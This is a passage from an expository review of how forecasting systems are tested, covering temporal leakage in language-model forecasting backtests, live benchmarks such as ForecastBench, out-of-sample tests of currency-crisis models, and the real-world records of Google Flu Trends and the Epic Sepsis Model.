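Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to keep out later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages from before each question opened, then had a language model grade about 100 pages per question for information from after that date.

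| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving strong clues | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. For a question about North Korean missile tests, with a cut-off in November 2021, the filter let through a database that was first published in 2017 but had since been extended to cover launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits. If a timeline of relations between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it reveals that there was no war by 2024.

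El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and improved to 0.108 with the leaking pages. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of leaks on an ordinary backtest, because they used only questions for which the search had found the answer and removed the clean pages, which would normally far outnumber the leaking ones.

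Even with a perfect date filter, search results can hint at what happened later, because today's search engine ranks old pages using data from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

#### Filters that read the pages

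Several research groups now use a second language model to screen each page before the forecasting model sees it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 61 questions with and without such a filter. The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Four of the five models had scored between 60 and 70 without it, so they lost about half of their apparent forecasting performance.

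Leakage may not explain the whole drop. The filter compares each page with the known answer, so it may also remove a legitimate forecast that turned out to be right. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point to one case, a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Their own screening model is given neither the question nor the answer and assesses only whether the text was public at the time.

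In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) also screen pages without using the question, and their audit found leakage in only 1.37% of the search results that remained. That rate is low per result, but a model could see up to 20 results in each trial. If leaks were independent, about 24% of trials with 20 results would include at least one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar figure from another backtest, in which a second model still flagged a possible leak in 14 of the 76 questions that involved web search (18%) after precautions were taken.

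Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much leaked information affects a forecast. They split a model's explanation into individual claims, check when each became public, and estimate each claim's influence by leaving out different combinations of claims. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B, adding date-filtered search raised accuracy (here 100% minus the Brier score) from 80.5% to 85.4%, but the share of the reasoning that relied on later information also rose, from 5.2% to 13.1%.

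Adding a check of every claim reduced that share to 1.8% and accuracy only to 83.9%. Across three models, the check removed 83% to 89% of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But the method can find only leakage that appears in the explanation, so the small drop does not establish that most of the accuracy was genuine.

### What a model learned in training

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not fully keep that knowledge out of a backtest. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and asked them 477 questions that resolved later. Some of the answers were in the models' training data, and others came too late to be included. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of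 the gap between them.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Models trained for reasoning had larger gaps than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. A researcher who checked the reasoning for such references could therefore have wrongly concluded that the models were not using later information.

Researchers therefore prefer questions that resolved after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text is supposed to end. The cut-offs that developers publish may be wrong. One version of GPT-4o had an official cut-off of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. This might have been a lucky guess, since news reports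 had discussed a November meeting in advance. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody has updated the model since.

#### Why a drop after the cut-off proves little

A common check for leakage is to compare scores before and after the cut-off. *Profit Mirage* (2025) applied it to trading programs built on language models and reports that their returns vanished on market data from after the models' release. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that the Sharpe ratio falls by 51% to 62% after the cut-off, but describes the bias as modest when models use news to forecast returns. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), which reviews 18 trading studies, adds that giving a model only old documents doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of later events.

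Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can fail badly. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts. The models had more recent background knowledge for questions close to their cut-offs, a legitimate advantage that looks just like leakage.

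Zhang and Stadie also prove that the scores alone are always compatible with a range of explanations, from no leakage to a great deal of it, and that adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. Researchers need a comparison from outside the backtest, such as a second model trained only on data from before both periods.

Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cut-off and 0.20 on questions from after it. Model B, whose cut-off precedes both sets of questions, scores 0.19 and 0.21. B's change of 0.02 can't come from leakage, so leakage is estimated to have lowered A's first score by 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.03, and the corrected score is 0.18. This works only if both models' forecasts get worse by the same amount as their legitimate knowledge ages. If B is much weaker than A, it may barely benefit from recent knowledge, which would make the estimate of leakage too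 high.

#### How a partial memory inflates a score

A model doesn't need to have memorized an outcome to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the original, and since the Brier score squares errors,

gain from leakage = honest Brier score × w × (2 − w)

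If the forecast without leakage is 30% and the event happens, the score is 0.49. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, and lowers the score to 0.1225, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. The formula also implies that leakage improves the score most for events that surprised people, which are the events an early warning system is meant to catch.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the documents given to one copy. When the training text had no documents about a question, the two copies did equally well. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain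 was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

They then tested commercial models for leakage. Five models that seemed to show leakage in a simple before-and-after comparison showed no significant leakage when compared with a matched model, although these tests could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. For GPT-5.5, they had a better comparison, archived forecasts that older models in the same family had made before the outcomes existed. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cut-off than just after (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

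GPT-5.5's jump of 0.078 is the strongest sign of leakage they found in a current forecasting model, but it is based on only 60 questions from before the cut-off. A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not significant. The 0.078 may also overstate how much GPT-5.5 gained, because in the experiment with planted leaks, a jump of 0.052 at the cut-off corresponded to an average gain of only 0.024 per question.

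Training a model without the later text avoids these corrections. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, each only on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. When they forecast financial returns, the apparent return was 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation higher with models whose training text covered the outcome period. These models can show that leakage matters, but with only 1.3 billion parameters they can't substitute for a much larger commercial model.

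### Forecasts of events still to come

In a live test, the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. The best-known live test for language models is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

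Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for differences in the questions asked since. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for fall 2026. Early live results can also change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking in March, but only one was by April.

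ForecastBench, a live test, also allows a shortcut, because it gives participants the current market price and a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore an achievement, but it doesn't show that either the matching system or the superforecasters add much to the market's forecast.

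Live results have sometimes contradicted backtests. In 2024, Phan and colleagues titled a report on a language model forecaster *LLMs are superhuman forecasters*. The report relied on resolved questions and date-filtered search. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, in live Metaculus tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time, though in one quarter the difference could have been chance. The systems and questions differed, so we can't attribute the whole contradiction to leakage.

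Comparing the scores directly is even less reliable. The best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.102, while the best models in Wang and colleagues' careful backtest of July 2026 scored about 0.17. Brier scores depend on how likely the events are, so this gap doesn't mean the newer models are worse. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate b will average b × (1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.0475 when b is 5%. A set with many unlikely events therefore produces low scores whether or not the forecaster has any skill.

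To learn whether backtests predict live results, researchers have to run the same systems through both. Chai and colleagues did this with five forecasting methods. The filtered backtest scores had a correlation of 0.92 with scores from one week in May 2026 on FutureX, another live test. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the correlation uses 11 backtest runs, nine of which are repeat runs of three methods, and a single week of live scores is noisy. The researchers' own system finished fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks.

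### When a backtest is good evidence

The main argument for backtests is that they are fast. A developer who changes a system can find out the same day whether the change helped, while a live test would take weeks or, for banking crises, decades. Backtests also let researchers give every system the same questions. In live tests the questions keep changing, so a higher score this month may mean only that the questions were easier.

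Wang and colleagues asked eight models the same 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, with and without access to news from before that date. All eight improved with the news, and those that read the most pages generally improved most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without sources, but it read less than one page per question when it had access to them, and other models caught up. A live test could have separated the models' knowledge from their research this cleanly only by running every version on the same day.

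The precautions Wang and colleagues took are a good guide to what a backtest of a language model needs. They used questions that resolved after the models' training cut-offs. Many questions came from calendars of economic releases published before July 1, with thresholds set by a fixed rule, so later news couldn't influence the choice. Half the search results came from an archive of pages captured before that date. They also tested the models without any sources, and the best did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so the models' training data doesn't seem to have included the outcomes. But they acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible.

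With the leaks mostly closed, the best model's squared error was still about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. On 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market. This is decent evidence of skill. But all the questions share one forecast date, so a single surprise could affect many answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, where a system that assumed the right winner would have appeared highly skilled on dozens of political questions. They recommend repeating the test from several dates.

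A backtest can keep later documents out of its archive and still use the outcomes to choose its questions. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) let models read only Reddit posts from before a cut-off and found that this improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. But it had first used a program that was given each prediction market's outcome to search the archive for strong evidence, and kept 216 of the 3,427 resolved markets. This selected markets where reading old posts was likely to help. The cut-off was also just one day before each market closed, which would be a very short lead time for most early warning systems.

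Leakage matters less for ranking systems than for measuring how good they are, but it can still change the ranking if some systems gain more from it than others. Paleka and colleagues warn that this may happen, and Li and colleagues' results support them. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a better Brier score than GPT-5.1 (0.136 against 0.204). On later questions, which neither could have seen in training, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23). DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of 2024 and GPT-5.1's only to September, so a researcher who used the 2024 questions would probably have picked the wrong model.

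A backtest of a language model also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues' 287 questions will no longer be a fair test of new models trained on text from after July 2026, so someone will have to write new questions. Most early warning systems for famines or banking crises are ordinary statistical models and don't have this problem. A logistic regression fitted to data from before 1990 contains no information about the 1990s unless the developer adds it, so another researcher can repeat the test years later with the same archived data.

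## The same models before and after the test period

Before Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997 and set off the Asian financial crisis, economists had proposed several models for predicting currency crises. The models fitted earlier crises well, but the economists had used those crises to build them. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how much three of the models would have helped an analyst in late 1996.

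The developers designed their models before the test period, so they could not have picked indicators with the Asian crisis in mind. Unlike a backtest, this kind of study doesn't rely on anyone hiding the outcomes from them.

### Choosing thresholds by noise and signal

In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed the signals approach, which treats an unusual value of any of several economic indicators as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. They define a currency crisis as a month in which a weighted average of depreciation and loss of foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

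Berg and Pattillo explain how the method sets its thresholds. Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals in the 20% of months when credit grew fastest in that country. The percentile is the same for every country, and the developer chooses the one that minimizes the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / sensitivity

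This ratio is the inverse of s / f, the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis. The best of the original 15 indicators was the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation), measured against its trend. Its ratio was 0.25, so a signal multiplied the odds by four. A crisis followed within two years of about 18% of all months on record and about 47% of months with a signal. If an indicator's ratio is above 1, crises are less common after its signals than at other times.

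The ratio takes little account of missed crises. A threshold so extreme that the indicator signals only once in 25 years, shortly before a crisis, has a perfect ratio of zero. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, note that when crises are rare, minimizing the ratio can produce thresholds that miss a large share of them.

Kaminsky later combined the indicators by adding up their signals, giving more weight to indicators with lower ratios. The probability assigned to each total is how often a crisis followed in the historical record when the total was that high.

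Some of the original results could not be reproduced, even without adding new crises. Kaminsky and colleagues had reported 12 useful indicators, but when Berg and Pattillo repeated the analysis for the same 20 countries and years, only eight of the 12 had ratios below 1. The ratio for stock prices rose from 0.47, one of the best, to 1.81. They also could not reproduce 14 of the 76 crisis dates, and they found that small revisions to the IMF's data could strongly affect the results.

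### The Asian crisis

Berg and Pattillo fitted the signals model to data up to April 1995, the latest that an analyst in April 1997 could have used with a 24-month window. They applied the model to 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996 and counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis was above 25%.

| | 1970 to April 1995 | May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (months followed by a crisis) | 18% | 27% |
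| Sensitivity | 41% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 37% | 37% |

Peirce's measure, sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, fell from 0.26 in the first period to 0.10 in the second, so the model lost about three fifths of its apparent skill. Precision, in the last row, stayed the same because crises were more common in the second period, which makes any alarm more likely to be right. If the base rate had stayed at 18%, precision would have fallen to 26%.

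The alarms were still better than guessing. A crisis followed 37% of months with an alarm and 24% of months without one, a difference that Berg and Pattillo find statistically significant. But their test treats the 460 country-months as independent, and consecutive months in one country usually lead up to the same crisis, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

Throughout 1996, the model gave both Thailand, where the crisis began, and Indonesia a crisis probability below 17%. The probabilities for Brazil and the Philippines were consistently above 30%, although neither had a crisis in 1997 by the model's definition. The model did better at ranking countries by how badly they would be hit in 1997. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.54.

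The other two models did no better than guessing. Frankel and Rose built their model on annual data and defined a crash as a depreciation of at least 25% in a year that was also at least 10 percentage points greater than the previous year's. Most of the Asian devaluations came late in 1997, so none of the countries had a crash in the annual data. Berg and Pattillo therefore compared the model's probabilities with the size of each depreciation, and found no significant relationship.

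The third model, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, had the most impressive historical result, explaining 69% of the variation in how severely Mexico's crisis of December 1994 affected 20 emerging markets. But it used six explanatory terms for 20 countries, and six columns of random numbers would explain 32% of the variation on average. When Berg and Pattillo applied the same equation to 1997, it explained 1% of the variation in the rankings, and the best variant explained 5%.

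#### Data after the fit and data after the design

Tornell then published a modified version of the model, which predicted the 1997 crisis well when fitted only to the 1994 crisis. This was an out-of-sample success by the usual definition, because no data from 1997 went into the coefficients. But Tornell had chosen the modifications after 1997, and Berg and Pattillo point out that these apparently small changes made the difference between failure and success. They cite a study by Bussière and Mulder in which the modified model did poorly on the crises of 1998.

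Berg and Pattillo conclude that the only tough enough test of a model is whether it predicts events that happened after it was designed. "We can be confident that future papers will predict past crises," they write. Edison extended the signals approach at the Federal Reserve and reports in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, but Edison extended it after those crises.

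Even a test on later events can involve selection on the outcome. Berg and Pattillo studied 1997 because so many crises happened then, which is partly why the base rate in their test is so high. IMF staff have avoided this problem by tracking several models continuously since 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, found that one model with a long forecast horizon did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The results for another model were unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

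### The crisis of 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, attempted something easier than early warning. They already knew that a crisis had occurred and which countries it had hit, and they looked for any factor measured in 2006 or earlier that could explain why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. They estimated severity from changes in national income, stock prices, exchange rates and credit ratings.

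They tried 65 possible causes, one at a time, while allowing for each country's population and income. Only the size of the rise in share prices before the crisis robustly predicted severity. The rise in house prices did not, and neither did the quality of bank regulation. A shorter account, *Predicting Crises, Part II* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009), reports weaker evidence that countries with large current account deficits, or with small reserves relative to their short-term debt, were also more vulnerable.

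This was a search through known outcomes rather than a test of a finished model. With 65 candidates, about three should pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the one success is weak evidence. The 64 failures are more informative, as failures on known events usually are. Rose and Spiegel suggest that the causes may have differed between countries, or that a global or contagious shock hit countries regardless of their own weaknesses. Either explanation would make a single warning model less likely to work.

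Their measure of severity may also be at fault. It makes Japan look relatively unaffected because the yen rose in 2008, even though Japanese output was collapsing. Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, measured the crisis from late 2008 to early 2009 instead of by calendar year, and found that countries with larger reserves in 2007 suffered less. Recent real appreciation of the currency also predicted devaluation. They chose their dates after the crisis too, but earlier studies had already singled out reserves as a leading indicator, so the result did not come from an unrestricted search.

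#### A model from 1999

Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, gives the best evidence that a crisis model can keep working. Bussière took a formula that he and Mulder had published in 1999 and applied it to 19 countries from September to December 2008, without re-estimating anything:

crisis index = −20.78 − 0.38 × real depreciation + 0.28 × short-term debt / reserves + 1.67 × current account deficit

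Real depreciation is the percentage change over the previous four years, the debt ratio is a percentage, and the deficit is a percentage of GDP. A higher index means a larger fall in the currency or a greater loss of reserves.

The predictions were good for a ten-year-old formula with three variables. Their correlation with the actual index was 0.59, so the formula explained 34% of the variation, compared with an adjusted 48% for the crises used to fit it. The five countries with the highest predictions (Turkey, Hungary, Brazil, Poland and Chile) were all among the nine worst hit.

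The formula did less well on Russia, ranking it sixteenth of 19 when it was the second worst hit. Much of the correlation also comes from Venezuela, which had the second-lowest prediction and the lowest actual index. The formula predicted Venezuela well, but without that country the correlation drops to 0.40, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero in a sample of 18.

The predictions were also far too low overall, averaging about −2 while the actual index averaged 14. Bussière suggests this was because the formula left out contagion and this was the first global crisis. The formula could help identify which countries were most vulnerable, but an alarm set at a fixed level would have missed most of them.

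Bussière froze the coefficients but knew the outcomes and could choose which old model to test. Economists built many crisis models in the 1990s, and they have less reason to write a paper about one of their own if it failed. This is less of a problem for Berg and Pattillo's test because they evaluated other people's models, including two that did badly.

### Better methods and fixed thresholds

Developers have since changed both how they estimate the probability of a crisis and how they decide when it is high enough for an alarm. Sarlin and von Schweinitz studied the choice of alarm threshold. Developers usually fit a model that estimates the probability of a crisis in each quarter, then choose the threshold that would have given the best trade-off between missed crises and false alarms in past data.

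The costs alone are enough to determine the threshold if the probabilities are accurate. Let μ be the cost of a missed crisis and 1 − μ the cost of a false alarm. When the probability of a crisis is p, staying silent has an expected cost of μ × p, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − μ) × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 1 − μ

If a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, then μ is 0.8 and the system should issue an alarm whenever the probability of a crisis is above 20%. This calculation doesn't use past data, so a threshold adjusted to past data partly reflects noise.

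Sarlin and von Schweinitz first simulated data in which the indicators were unrelated to the crises. The fitted model with its optimized threshold still appeared useful. Its apparent advantage over ignoring the model was 0.03 with 100 simulated observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000, although the true advantage was zero.

In further simulations, in which one indicator did matter, they fitted the models to half of the data and tested them on the rest. The optimized thresholds nearly always did better on the first half. On the second half, thresholds fixed in advance did better on average, but they beat the optimized ones in only slightly more than 50% of the simulations, and most of the differences were not significant. About half the time, chance shifts the best threshold in the same direction in both halves, and the optimized threshold does slightly better, but the rest of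 the time it does considerably worse.

The optimized threshold also moves whenever someone adds new data. A country could therefore go from safe to endangered without any change in its economy, which would be hard for a regulator to explain. But a fixed threshold depends on accurate probabilities. For example, a 20% threshold applied to the State Failure Task Force's uncorrected probabilities would have raised a false alarm for Brazil.

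In *Toward robust early-warning models*, Holopainen and Sarlin (2016) compared conventional statistics with machine learning on 15 banking crises in 15 EU countries. They tested each method in two ways. In cross-validation, they randomly divided the quarters into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. In the recursive test, which was a backtest, they moved the cut-off forward every quarter from the second quarter of 2005 and allowed for publication delays.

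Machine learning methods, such as neural networks, generally did better than conventional ones in both tests. Several of the differences were not statistically significant, but combining models into one forecast gave a significant improvement both times. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since comparisons on other data have found that machine learning adds little to conventional logistic regression.

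The recursive test is also less strict than it sounds. Holopainen and Sarlin chose each method's settings by cross-validation, using random groups that included quarters from after 2005. In one version they also trained the models on quarters already labeled pre-crisis, although with a three-year horizon nobody could have known in 2006 which quarters those were. They acknowledge that they could not use the figures as first published. A test that starts in 2005 also mostly measures whether a method would have predicted one event, the global financial crisis, as it reached different countries.

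### Overfitting and people who act on the finding

A model can do worse after publication even without overfitting. Investors may trade on a published pattern until it disappears, and a government that acts on a warning may prevent the predicted crisis. Finance has enough published patterns for researchers to estimate the effect of publication separately from that of overfitting.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years each study covered, strategies based on these characteristics earned on average 26% less between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication.

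Few investors knew about the finding in the second period, so the 26% drop is mostly due to overfitting and similar statistical bias. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on that bias, since some investors may have heard of the result early. They estimate that investors who learned from the publication caused the further drop of 32 percentage points. Consistent with this, returns remained higher for strategies that relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, because investors have more difficulty exploiting a pattern in those stocks.

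Wiecki and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms written by users of the online platform Quantopian. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its results on market data from after it was finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. The more backtests a user had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest, as you would expect from overfitting. The algorithms were not published academic findings, so copying by other investors is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall.

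But the 2.5% is low partly because the later results are noisy. Some of the algorithms had only about six months of later results, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 1, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only a third of the variation in six-month results, though that is still much more than 2.5%. A statistical model that used many features of the backtest, including its volatility, explained 17%.

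There is no comparable estimate for crisis models. Berg and Pattillo mention that a successful warning system might stop working once published, because governments or lenders would react. This can hardly explain the signals model's decline in 1995 and 1996, when almost nobody was using it. Overfitting, a change in the causes of crises and chance are more likely reasons.

According to Bussière, if governments act on a model's warnings, later periods should have fewer crises, the remaining ones should be those the model can't explain, and the indicators should generally improve. Many countries did build up large reserves in the 2000s, which is consistent with this, though they may have had other reasons. If published warnings instead frighten investors into selling the currency, the model will seem more accurate than before. Bussière doubts that either effect is usually strong, because few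 people take the models seriously and acting to prevent a crisis hurts governments politically.

### The case for testing on all the data

Inoue and Kilian (2004), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that a pattern found in the full record may be real even if it fails a test on held-back data, contrary to a common assumption. Researchers can search for a model that passes a test on either the full record or held-back data, as Tornell's modified model illustrates, and statisticians can correct both tests for the search. The test on held-back data uses fewer observations, so it's more likely to miss a real effect. Inoue and Kilian conclude that results from the full record will typically be more credible.

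Suppose an indicator is on 30% of the time and catches 60% of crises, and the record contains 12 crises. If the developer tests it on all 12, it needs at least seven hits to pass at the 5% level and has a 67% chance of getting them. If the developer holds back the last six crises for the test, it needs at least five hits and has a 23% chance, so the developer would wrongly discard a useful indicator more than three quarters of the time.

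The advantage shrinks when the developer has tried many indicators. If the developer tried ten, a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by ten. An indicator then needs nine hits on the full record to pass, and the useful one has a 23% chance of doing so. That is still better than holding back six crises, because the developer would first have to pick the right indicator from the ten using only the other six crises. If the developer tried 1,000 variants, passing takes 11 hits out of 12, and the useful indicator's chance falls to 2%.

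Inoue and Kilian's argument therefore applies best to early warning systems with few past events and a short, complete list of the variants tried. A central bank testing three indicators from earlier research against 12 banking crises should probably use all 12 crises. The argument is much weaker if nobody recorded which variants were tried, because the correction for searching depends on that list. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Berg and Pattillo warn that a model fitted to countries that restricted international capital flows may not work once money can move freely, and no correction for searching will reveal that problem.

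The objection concerns dividing up data that already exist. Testing an old model on a new crisis discards nothing, since the model could be fitted to all the data available at the time. But a new crisis may still be a small test. Across 23 countries, the model by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the outcomes of 1997, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.5, even if we treat the countries as independent. This rules out a fit close to that of 1995, when the model explained 69% of the variation, but not a correlation of 0.4, about what Bussière's formula achieved without Venezuela.

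## Systems watched in real use: flu searches, sepsis alerts and recession rules

Google Flu Trends, the Epic Sepsis Model and the Sahm rule all started with very good results on past data. Hardly anyone relied on the currency-crisis models that economists tested on the events of 1997, but these three systems had much larger audiences, and outsiders could compare their output with events for years.

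### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out one to two weeks late. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share almost immediately from people's Google searches. Google's engineers had fitted the model to CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and checked it on the 2007–08 season. The average correlation with the CDC's figures across nine regions was 0.97, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*.

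This was a better test than back-validation because the engineers had held back the last season's data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, explains that the close match on the held-back data suggested the model was not overfitted.

To build the model, the engineers started with weekly counts for the 50 million most common searches and looked for those that best tracked the CDC's figures. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that they kept 45. The CDC figures contained only 1,152 data points, so many searches could match them by coincidence. Others could match because they also peak in winter. Searches about high school basketball matched well, and the engineers removed them by hand.

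Some winter searches were harder to spot. Cook and colleagues show that 42% of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu such as pneumonia, 16% concerned related diseases such as strep throat, and 12% concerned antibiotics. Only 8% was about the symptoms of flu itself.

Testing on the held-back 2007–08 season could not reveal this weakness because it was another winter. A search term that tracks cold weather would have matched flu that season about as well as in the four years before.

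#### A flu that came in spring

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States. From late March to early August, the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.29. It recovered to 0.92 in the larger autumn wave, but the estimates were much too low. Over the whole pandemic period they fell short by an average of 1.4 percentage points of doctor visits, more than five times the average error in the six earlier seasons. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error, since estimates that were always half the CDC's figures would still have a correlation of 1.

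Google released an updated model that September. Cook and colleagues report that it had a correlation of 0.945 for the spring and summer wave, but Google had trained the model on that wave, so the result is in-sample. The correlation of 0.985 for the autumn is better evidence because most of the autumn came after the training data ended.

The updated model later erred in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In the 2012–13 season its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure and peaked three weeks late, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes. Google recalibrated the model again and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

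A forecast based only on the CDC's late figures and the time of year would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Over the period after the 2009 update, the simpler forecast's average error was 0.311, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Relative to that forecast, Google's skill was 1 − 0.486/0.311, or −0.56.

Google Flu Trends was a poor substitute for the CDC's reports, but it could have been a helpful addition to them. A forecast that combined Google's estimates with the late CDC figures had an average error of 0.232, which is a skill of +0.25.

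#### Explanations for the errors

Cook and colleagues suggest that people searched differently in 2009, partly because the outbreak began in warm weather. They also note that the CDC counts doctor visits rather than infections, and that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic. They conclude that both versions of the model performed well overall.

News coverage can't easily account for the two years of later overestimates, though it is a common explanation because alarming reports make healthy people search for flu. Google also changed its search engine in ways that may have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms.

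Search data may still be useful for surveillance. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (*Twitter*, 2014) write that the problems of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to work with big data. But the engineers could not have tested in 2008 how the model would respond to a spring pandemic or a redesigned search page, because neither was in the record.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

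In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported a much lower AUC of 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%. AUCs from outside evaluations at different hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

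The gap had several likely causes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention that the model transferred poorly between hospitals and that Epic had tested it against an outcome that was not a clinical definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor.

#### Scores that follow the doctor

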